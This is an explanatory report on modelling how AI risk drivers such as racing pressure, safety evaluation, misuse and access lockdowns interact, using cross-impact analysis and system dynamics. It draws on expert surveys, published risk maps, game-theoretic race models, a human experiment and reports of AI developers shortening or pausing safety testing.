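# Modelling how AI risk drivers interact: cross-impact analysis and system dynamics

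## What it means for AI risks to interact

Most assessments of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate each danger separately, such as the likelihood of an AI-assisted cyberattack or the harm that false information could do. But the conditions behind these dangers can affect one another, in which case separate estimates may be misleading. Cross-impact analysis and system dynamics are two families of methods for working out the effects of such interactions. Analysts have used them to study factories, cities and national economies since the middle of the twentieth century. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the modelling of interdependent risks as an open problem for the most advanced AI models, although regulatory texts such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already refer to risk modelling.

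### Drivers and interactions

A risk driver is a condition that raises or lowers the chance or severity of harm from AI. One example is racing pressure, the incentive to develop or release AI faster because rivals may get there first. Another is evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before and after release, and which normally lowers risk. A driver need not be harmful in itself. Racing pressure, for example, does harm indirectly when a hurried developer misses a problem that could kill people.

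Some risks simply add up. Suppose one company's chatbot gives bad medical advice and another company's image generator helps fraudsters. If neither problem makes the other more likely or more damaging, the total harm is the sum of the harms from each, and researchers can study the two problems separately.

Two AI risk drivers interact when one has a causal effect on the other, or when their combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This report uses two examples of the causal kind throughout. In the first, racing pressure weakens evaluation. A developer who expects a rival's release next week cuts testing short or leaves out external testers. In the second, misuse prompts a security lockdown. Someone uses a model in an attack, and the developer or a government responds by tightening access to the model, to information about it, or to its weights (the learned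 numbers that determine its behaviour). Both links are plausible but need evidence, which later sections weigh.

The two cases can connect to form a loop. Thin evaluation misses a dangerous ability, an attacker finds it, a lockdown follows, outside testers lose their access, and evaluation becomes thinner still. This is feedback, in which a change travels through a chain of causes and returns to where it started. This loop is a reinforcing loop because it amplifies the original change. The same lockdown may also keep the next attacker out, which reduces misuse and therefore the demand for further lockdown. That is a balancing loop, which counteracts the change. An arrow diagram can show both loops but not which will dominate, because that depends on how strong each link is and how long it takes to act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that feedback can make small initial effects grow exponentially,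 which is a reason not to dismiss a weak link too early.

Drivers can also combine without either causing the other. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors go through pairs of a system's features and ask whether each combination opens a new path to harm, amplifies an existing one, or changes its character. In its example, strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could together support attack planning that no two of them would allow. Interactions do not always increase risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that more capable AI may both help attackers and improve defensive security tools. A model that includes only the first effect will overstate the danger.

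### A calculation with two events

An interaction between two harmful events can change the chance that both happen. In an invented example, each event has a 20% chance of happening this year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

Now suppose the second event has a 60% chance if the first has happened and a 10% chance if it has not. Its overall chance is

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20,

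which is still 20%. Anyone who looked at the two events separately would notice no difference. But the chance of both is now 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%, three times what it was.

| Outcome | Independent events | Linked events |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 4% | 12% |
| Only the first happens | 16% | 8% |
| Only the second happens | 16% | 8% |
| Neither happens | 64% | 72% |

The last row shows that the link makes a year with no harmful event *more* likely, because the two events now tend to happen together. Whether the linked world is riskier depends on what one means by risk, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes about compound failures in general. The average number of events is 0.4 in both columns. If each event causes one unit of damage and the two together cause two, the expected damage is also 0.4 units in both columns. But if the two together cause ten units, because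 the people who could have handled one emergency cannot handle both, the expected damage is 0.72 units for independent events and 1.36 for linked ones.

Even when damage simply adds up, the sum is only right if each part comes from an assessment of the whole system. An analyst who studied the second event by assuming the first never happens would report a chance of 10%. Adding that figure to the 20% for the first event would give too low a total.

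The first event may cause the second, or a third condition may cause both, and the 12% is consistent with either explanation. For example, a period of fierce competition could have a one-in-three chance of occurring. If it occurs, each event has a 60% chance, independently of the other, and if it doesn't, neither event happens. Each event then has a 20% chance overall, and the chance of both is ⅓ × 0.60 × 0.60 = 12%, so every number in the right-hand column stays the same.

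But which explanation is right matters for choosing an intervention. If the first event causes the second, preventing the first cuts the chance of the second from 20% to 10%. If competition causes both, preventing the first leaves the chance of the second at 20%. More data on how often the events coincide can't by itself show which explanation is right. That requires evidence about the causal link, such as what happened when someone changed one driver and left the rest alone.

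### A ranking that takes risks one at a time

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts estimated severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

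For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The experts made separate estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks.

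Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These are the five they rated most severe:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
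| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%. The order within the top five means little because their severities differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale. The percentages average the opinions of a panel that Saeri and colleagues describe as specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

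The experts in the study rated the severity of each risk, who is vulnerable to it and who should deal with it, and they named their top concerns, but they were not asked how one risk changes another. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not assess the chance of several catastrophes happening together, and that such outcomes are probably correlated. They also note that their categories forced separate labels onto risks that overlap or interact. The press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), tells readers not to combine the figures into one.

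If eighteen risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all eighteen always struck together, it would be 10%. We cannot tell from the survey's figures for single risks whether the risks are independent or occur together.

Many of the experts still considered interactions in their written comments. One called competitive dynamics "upstream to many of the risks" in other categories. Another traced severe scenarios to "corner-cutting on safety". In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, similarly describes competition to Burnham as a risk that creates other risks.

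This complicates the panel's estimates. If competition leads a developer to skip a test, and the untested model then helps someone build a weapon, it is unclear which risk the catastrophe should be counted under. In their published comments, two experts handled this in opposite ways. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because it directly causes other harms. The other gave the lack of transparency in AI systems a low chance of harm because the damage shows up under other risks. If the panel's averages include both approaches, a risk's ranking depends partly on whether experts counted harms under the risk that caused them or the risk that resulted.

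The study's definition of competitive dynamics adds to the problem because it includes both the race and the resulting increase in the risk of releasing unsafe systems. Racing pressure, as defined above, covers only the incentive, so its effect on evaluation remains a separate claim that evidence can support or undermine.

The ranking still shows which harms a broad panel of specialists considers serious in the near term, and a model of interactions would need a good reason to leave those out. It can also provide a rough check on such a model. If a simulation implies a negligible chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, its builder should explain why 21% is far too high.

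The ranking cannot identify the best place to intervene. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, and their second scenario improves everything at once. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls by about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics and about nine for weapons and cyberattacks, but there is no way to tell how much of the fall for weapons and cyberattacks the experts attributed to the improvement in competitive dynamics. A driver that does modest harm directly but increases several larger risks could be the better target.

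### Two families of methods

Cross-impact analysis began in 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasts could be based on people's views about how future events may interact. Their first version, Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method*, was a promotional card game for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described a future event and gave its probability. A roll of a twenty-sided die decided whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card listed how much more or less likely other events had become. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed the procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that a computer could run the game many times and count how often each event occurred. The method needs a list of events, a starting probability for each, and, for every ordered pair, an estimate of how likely the second event would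 be if the first happened. These estimates fill a cross-impact matrix, a table in which each entry records how one event or driver affects another. A matrix for *n* events has *n*² − *n* entries, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. The method then estimates how likely each event is once the effects of the others are included, and how that changes if a policy alters one of them. Gordon also points out that, as with the Delphi figures, it is unclear whether experts giving a starting probability have already allowed for the other events or are imagining this one alone. Some later versions avoid probabilities, such as cross-impact balances (CIB), which adds up influence scores to find combinations of conditions that support one another.

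System dynamics grew out of a problem at General Electric's household appliance plants, which sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, laid off half the staff. Managers there described the problem to Jay Forrester, an engineer who had built control systems for naval radar and then early digital computers before joining MIT's new management school in 1956. Forrester's *The beginning of system dynamics* describes how he learned the firm's rules for hiring and stocking, then used a notebook to calculate inventories, employees and orders week by week. Employment could swing up and down even when incoming orders stayed constant, so the swings could occur without the business cycle, which was the usual explanation. *Jay Wright Forrester* (Lane and Sterman, 2011) explains that each manager was reacting sensibly to local information, while delays and feedback turned those reactions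 into cycles. A system dynamics model needs stocks, which are accumulated quantities such as inventory, and flows, which are the rates at which stocks rise or fall. It also needs starting values, delays, and the rules by which people act on what they know. In AI, the stock might be models awaiting evaluation, with new models flowing in and completed tests flowing out. Such a model is used to study how a situation will unfold over time, and whether the situation's own structure produces the trouble that people blame on outside events.

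A basic cross-impact matrix covers events that may happen by some future year, but not the time between them, so it treats a lockdown a week after an attack the same as one two years later. System dynamics can represent the delay, but it needs an equation for every flow, including flows that nobody has measured. In 1975 John Stover explored combining system dynamics with a time-dependent form of cross-impact analysis in a simulation of Uruguay's economy.

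## Choosing the drivers and mapping their effects

Cross-impact analysis and system dynamics both begin with a list of drivers and claims about which driver affects which. Analysts often draw these claims as a causal loop diagram. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, with a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. For example, a plus sign on the arrow from misuse to lockdown means that more misuse leads to a tighter lockdown and less misuse leads to a looser one. The diagram contains no quantities, but a mistake in it will distort the results of a model based on it.

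The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Fix the question and the time horizon.
2. List the drivers that could change the answer, and the actors behind them.
3. Merge drivers that overlap.
4. Give each driver states that an observer could tell apart.
5. Draw the arrows, each with a sign and a delay.
6. Trace the loops.

### Which drivers to include

In the running example, the question is what would most reduce serious misuse of the leading AI models over the next three years. The four drivers are racing pressure, evaluation, misuse and lockdown. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

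The sign of an effect can depend on the study's time horizon. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that US restrictions on advanced chips for China created a black market and sped up China's own chip manufacturing. The effect of the restrictions on China's chip supply might therefore be negative over one year but positive over ten. An analyst who needs both effects should draw two paths, a negative one and a positive one that runs through domestic manufacturing with a longer delay.

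A short list of drivers keeps the analysis manageable. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes the future of AI with 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible states. A scenario is one state chosen for every driver, so there are 15,116,544 possible scenarios. Four drivers with two states each give 16. Going from 14 drivers to four also reduces the number of possible arrows between them from 182 to 12, few enough for a person to examine each causal claim properly.

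But a short list can leave out an actor whose behaviour closes a loop. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) suggests asking which actors are involved, how decisions are spread among them, and where their incentives align or conflict. The environmental study *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives a good example of such a loop. People use AI to spread misinformation about climate science, which weakens public demand for environmental regulation. The resulting deregulation benefits the same people, so they keep spreading misinformation. An analyst who left them out would have a chain that ends at weaker regulation, and no reason to expect the misinformation to continue.

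*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes one AI developer cutting its safety testing and others coming under pressure to match it. A map with a single box for "the developer" cannot show this effect, because thin evaluation at one company adds to racing pressure at the others. The running example treats developers as a group and leaves the effect out, so it may understate how fast testing deteriorates.

### Overlapping and vague drivers

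Double counting happens when the same thing appears in a map under two names. For example, the "competitive dynamics" of Saeri and colleagues covers both the race and unsafe releases, so an analyst who also included a separate driver for unsafe release would count those releases twice.

Inside a loop, this can change the kind of answer a model gives. Suppose one extra unit of misuse leads to a tighter lockdown, then to thinner evaluation, and then to another 0.6 units of misuse. Those 0.6 units lead to a further 0.36, and so on. The total settles at

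1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units.

If the analyst lists "thin evaluation" and "too few outside testers" as separate drivers and gives each the full effect, one unit of misuse leads to 1.2 more units, which lead to another 1.44, and the total grows without limit. Because of this double counting, the analyst would report a runaway spiral when the true effect is bounded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* cautions that reinforcing effects may remain bounded, and that their strength has to come from evidence about the particular system.

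Two drivers should probably be merged if nobody can think of a realistic case in which one is high and the other is low. A high correlation in survey data can also hint that two drivers overlap. In the study by Kilian and colleagues, the scores for "dominant risk" and "technical risk" had a correlation of 0.994, out of a maximum of 1. They acknowledge that their dimensions are not all mutually exclusive.

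A driver that acts only through one other driver could also be merged. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, concluded that AI's effect on cybersecurity contributes to existential risk only by changing relations between states, and suggested that one could treat it as part of those relations. By the same reasoning, evaluation could be merged into misuse in the running example, since it affects only misuse. It stays separate because longer testing is one of the interventions the question is about, and because both racing and lockdown act through it.

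Vague drivers are a different problem because their arrows have no definite sign. Kilian's three basic drivers are trust, power and incentives, each of which Kilian calls "a complex superclass of motivations and capacities". Power can move from the public to companies or from companies to governments, and these changes may have opposite effects on the risk of war. So an arrow can't start from "more power" until someone specifies whose power it is. Kilian does narrow the drivers by dividing them into levels from the individual to the world and proposing measures such as the demand for AI skills. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the category of "structural risk" will also have vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important.

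A familiar word can refer to two different drivers. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, uses "misuse" to mean organisations relying on language models for difficult judgements that the models may be unable to make well. In the running example, it means deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack. Evidence that a security lockdown stops criminals would be of little use in assessing misuse in Pilditch's sense.

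Writing down observable states exposes many of these problems. The thresholds below are arbitrary, but two people should be able to agree on which side of them a given year falls.

| Driver | States | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | High or low | High if developers bring forward at least a quarter of major releases after a rival's announcement |
| Evaluation | Thin or thorough | Thin if a typical model gets less than four weeks of testing before release, or no outside testing |
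| Misuse | Frequent or rare | Frequent if investigators confirm at least ten serious attacks a year that used a leading model |
| Lockdown | Tight or open | Tight if only approved customers can use the strongest models |

The measure for lockdown deliberately refers to customers. If it referred to outside testers, a tight lockdown would mean thin evaluation by definition, and the arrow between them would only restate that definition. The measure for misuse has a weakness that is harder to remove. A lockdown may also restrict information about models, so investigators could confirm fewer attacks even if the number of attacks had not changed, which would make the lockdown look more effective than it was.

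### What an arrow means in published maps

Earlier maps of AI risk look alike, but their arrows represent different things. Many of these maps respond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 argument in Lawfare that thinking about AI risk only as misuse or accidents draws attention to the last step before a harm and away from the conditions that led to it.

The 2022 graph by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen was an early attempt to draw those conditions. Its arrows run from existing AI, through effects on things like social media and relations between states, to sources of existential catastrophe such as nuclear and biological weapons. Each arrow's colour shows the mechanism, such as an arms race or deliberate malicious use. The two researchers based the arrows on their reading of the literature. They largely set aside the benefits of AI, so the graph shows how risk can rise. None of the arrows they describe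 leads back to an earlier point.

They also tried comparing effects by counting arrows. Relations between states acted on five of the six sources of risk, while relations between states and citizens acted on only one. They call such deductions "speculative at best", which seems right because splitting biological risk into natural and engineered pandemics could add an arrow without changing anything in the world.

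Kilian and colleagues used a survey instead. They collected 79 sets of ratings for the likelihood of each possible condition and 42 for its impact, then calculated the correlations between the ratings and drew the stronger ones as a network. A link means that the ratings of two conditions were correlated. Respondents did not judge whether one condition causes another, and were told to consider each condition independently.

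Kilian and colleagues combined conditions by averaging their likelihood scores. Human-level AI scored 0.51 and a competitive transition to advanced AI scored 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. This can't be a probability, since two things can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens at all. The study aimed to explore a range of futures rather than predict one, and the scores may be good enough for that, but they can't be used to draw the arrows in a causal model.

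In other work, the arrows come from hypothetical stories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a race that leads a company to spend less on information security, after which someone leaks its AI system and a malicious user obtains it. Each step is plausible, but the story doesn't show how often it would happen. In another story, it takes both an intense race and poor safety practices to lead researchers to mistake progress in general abilities for progress in safety. Drawing a separate arrow from each cause would wrongly suggest that either was enough.

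Kilian's paper, first posted in June 2024, contains a causal loop diagram with plus and minus signs. For example, race dynamics increase the chance of conflict (plus), and disinformation decreases trust (minus). Kilian labels two loops, one about information and one about unequal power, and both are reinforcing. With only those two loops, a change would keep growing, for better or worse. The paper's text mentions regulators and legislatures that could limit this growth, though often slowly, and a model built from the diagram would need to include them.

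The most recent of these maps returns to chains. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws one example scenario for each of six risks as a flowchart, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The arrows show the order in which things happen. These scenarios fit the definition in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, where a risk scenario traces a single hazard to a concrete harm. The flowcharts are useful for deciding where to place safeguards. For biological weapons, one can limit what a design tool is able to do or prepare for the pandemic that might follow.

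But a chain has an end, so it would show lockdown as a safeguard against the attack and omit any effect on the people who test the next model. Chin examined the six risks independently, without probabilities, and notes that real risks are far more interconnected.

| Map | What a link means | Where it comes from | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022 | One thing can raise the risk of another by a named mechanism | Literature and argument | None described |
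| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | Ratings move together | Survey of experts and others | Links have no causal direction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | One risk could lead to another | Imagined scenarios | Described in words |
| Kilian, 2024 | One thing increases or decreases another | Literature and argument | Two labelled loops, both reinforcing |
| Chin, 2025 | One step follows another | One example scenario per risk | None in the basic chain |

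None of the five measured the strength of a causal effect. Their main use for a modeller is as a source of candidate arrows.

### The arrows and loops of the example

In the running example, an arrow from one driver to another means that changing the first would change the second if the remaining drivers were held fixed. For the signs on the arrows, an increase in a driver means more racing, more thorough evaluation, more frequent misuse or a tighter lockdown.

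| Arrow | Sign | Delay | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing → evaluation | − | 1 month | Developers shorten tests to release sooner |
| Evaluation → misuse | − | 6 months | Testers find dangerous abilities before attackers do |
| Misuse → lockdown | + | 1 month | Developers or governments restrict access after attacks |
| Lockdown → evaluation | − | 6 months | Outside testers lose access to new models |
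| Lockdown → misuse | − | 1 month | Attackers lose access |
| Lockdown → racing | + | 12 months | Rivals see less of one another's work and fear falling behind |
| Misuse → racing (disputed) | − | 6 months | Public backlash slows releases |

The delays matter as much as the signs, and can differ greatly within one system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the 2010 "flash crash" as an example of feedback, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and share prices collapsed. The fall took minutes, but as Chin points out, the market's shift to automated trading had taken years.

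A loop is a path of arrows that leads from a driver back to itself. It is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, because each pair of reversals cancels out. It is balancing if the number is odd. For example, more racing makes evaluation less thorough, which makes misuse more frequent, which tightens the lockdown, which increases racing. The first two links have minus signs, so the loop is reinforcing and the original increase in racing leads to a further increase.

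| Loop | Minus signs | Type | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse → lockdown → misuse | 1 | Balancing | 2 months |
| Evaluation → misuse → lockdown → evaluation | 2 | Reinforcing | 13 months |
| Racing → evaluation → misuse → lockdown → racing | 2 | Reinforcing | 20 months |
| Racing → evaluation → misuse → racing (disputed) | 3 | Balancing | 13 months |

Suppose a government imposes a lockdown today. Misuse starts to fall after one month. Evaluation weakens after six months, which starts to push misuse back up after twelve. The effect through racing adds to this upward pressure after nineteen months (12 + 1 + 6). Someone who studied only the first eleven months would conclude that the lockdown had worked. Over three years, it helps only if the early benefit is larger than the later damage, and the diagram doesn't show which is larger.

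The disputed arrow could have the wrong sign, not just the wrong strength. Attacks may lead the public to demand slower releases, but they may also persuade governments that they need better AI for defence. Kilian writes that disruptive intrusions into national systems have accelerated the move towards automated cyber defence. If that effect is stronger, the minus becomes a plus. The last loop then has only two minus signs, so instead of slowing racing it becomes another loop that speeds it up. As a simple sensitivity analysis, the modeller should run the analysis with a minus, with a plus and without the arrow, and check whether the conclusions change.

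Leaving out the other five possible arrows means assuming that their direct effects are negligible. That assumption is doubtful for at least one of them. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story, racing leads to misuse through poor information security, without any change in evaluation. Adding a positive arrow from racing to misuse would create a reinforcing loop through racing, misuse and lockdown that more thorough testing could not break.

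## Does racing pressure weaken evaluation?

In the running example, the arrow from racing pressure to evaluation has a minus sign and a delay of one month. The minus sign is right only if cutting tests brings a release forward and developers care enough about being first to accept the extra risk. Formal models of AI races generally assume that precautions take time, and they predict when racers will give them up.

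### When racers cut corners in theory

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

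Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*),

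or complete safety if µ/(*en*) is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
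| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. But if µ rises to 5, so that skill matters much more than the time saved on precautions, every figure in the "no team knows" column falls to zero. Whether racing undermines safety therefore depends on how much a developer gains by skipping precautions.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a similar dependence on the size of the risk. In their model, unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones (*s* now stands for speed), but each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Take a race in which the final prize is much larger than any profit along the way. Two safe racers split the prize. Two unsafe racers split it *s* times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is better for the pair if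 *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

However, racers copy whoever does better, and an unsafe racer beats a safe one outright. Over one race against each type of opponent, a safe racer collects half a prize. An unsafe one collects one and a half prizes, *s* times as fast, again with probability 1 − *p*. Safe behaviour spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

At a speed of 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the racers are better off acting unsafely, though this counts only their own gains and not harm to anyone else. Between the thresholds, they would do better if everyone acted safely, but they drift towards acting unsafely. Above 78%, the risk alone is enough to make them act safely. If the prize is so far away that profits along the way matter more than the prize itself, safe strategies can win at risk levels where they would lose a short race.

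Being behind doesn't always lead to recklessness either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states racing to deploy a risky technology. The state that is behind holds off unless it catches up, if hostility is only moderate or it is not very capable. It cuts corners when hostility is high and it is close enough to have a chance.

Theoretical results on secrecy also conflict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is safest, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, concluded that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can build a lead in secret has more to gain from abandoning restraint. Their two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, whereas Armstrong's teams choose once. The firms share a risk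 of disaster whenever the more capable one is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. If that risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can last, and at high levels racing is no longer a stable outcome.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance faster than safety research can follow, but they never shorten a test. Evaluation could therefore become inadequate for the AI models it covers even if every developer kept its testing time unchanged. The running example measures thin evaluation by counting weeks of testing and outside testers, so it would miss this.

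### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game much like the race in Han and colleagues' model. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company competing against one other company.

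In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also immediately earned the player 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split them.

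The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions: that players would choose Unsafe less often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. Unsafe play was almost equally common in the two groups, and appetite for risk did not clearly predict it. The signs of the regression results suggest more Unsafe play in a 10% group that the researchers added later, but a figure caption in the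 paper gives the opposite direction, so this is weak evidence.

The results that matter for AI races come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not predict in advance. The regressions covered 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from the second round onward. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If a player's chance of switching were otherwise 50%, it would rise to about 65%.

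The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. The ratio is 2.3 to 2.4 in simpler regressions, which assume that the effect is the same whatever the player did last. The type of regression that the researchers preregistered gives each pair of players its own baseline. There the ratio is only about 1.3, just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057), so some of the larger ratio may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

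The evidence on falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with 21% to 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, depending on whether the regression accounted for the player's first move. Only the 26% figure was statistically significant, and barely (*p* = 0.048). After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step ahead was associated with roughly 20% *higher* odds. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

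The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe that had little to do with catching up. A player who finished second never faced the setback, so someone with no hope of winning could collect the higher payments at no risk. In contrast, a real company in second place can still be sued, and an attacker can still use its model.

For a modeller, the experiment's biggest limitation is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so we can't tell from their results how much safer the players would have been without a race. We can learn more from the experiment about an effect that the running example leaves out, in which thin testing at one developer puts pressure on the others.

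These players also differ greatly from AI developers. The players risked only their own winnings, over nine rounds. Developers have specialist staff, regulators and long-term reputations, which could make them more careful. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, which could make developers less careful than someone risking their own money.

Language models can't yet fill this gap by standing in for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models and extended it to races of up to five players. The models behaved differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Models that could recall the rules well sometimes failed to keep track of the race.

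### What AI companies have done

The best-known evidence of shorter testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report based on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, while testers had only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some of the eight said OpenAI wanted to speed up releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

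The sources attributed the reported drop in testing time from months to days to competition, while OpenAI attributed it to efficiency gains from automated testing. Both could be true. If software runs the same tests in less time, a shorter test period can be just as thorough, and a developer gains less by skipping tests. But automation doesn't explain another of the newspaper's findings. OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on specialist material to see how dangerous they could become in the wrong hands, but had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models.

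Late or missing system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, are weaker evidence. In 2025 Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after opening the model to users. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders had less to check in both cases, but the developers may still have done the tests, and neither case shows that racing caused the delay or omission.

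Companies' safety policies provide more direct evidence that rivals matter. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In explaining the decision, Anthropic considered what would happen if one developer paused for safety.

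These texts show that developers take rivals into account when they decide how much safety to promise, but not that any developer ran fewer tests as a result. A company that wanted to move faster anyway could also use its rivals as an excuse.

Developers have also slowed down during a race. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its framework committed it to pause development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Evidence about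 risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported slowing such training too. Both companies have released some models to selected partners first, which can affect who gets to test them. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company has stopped.

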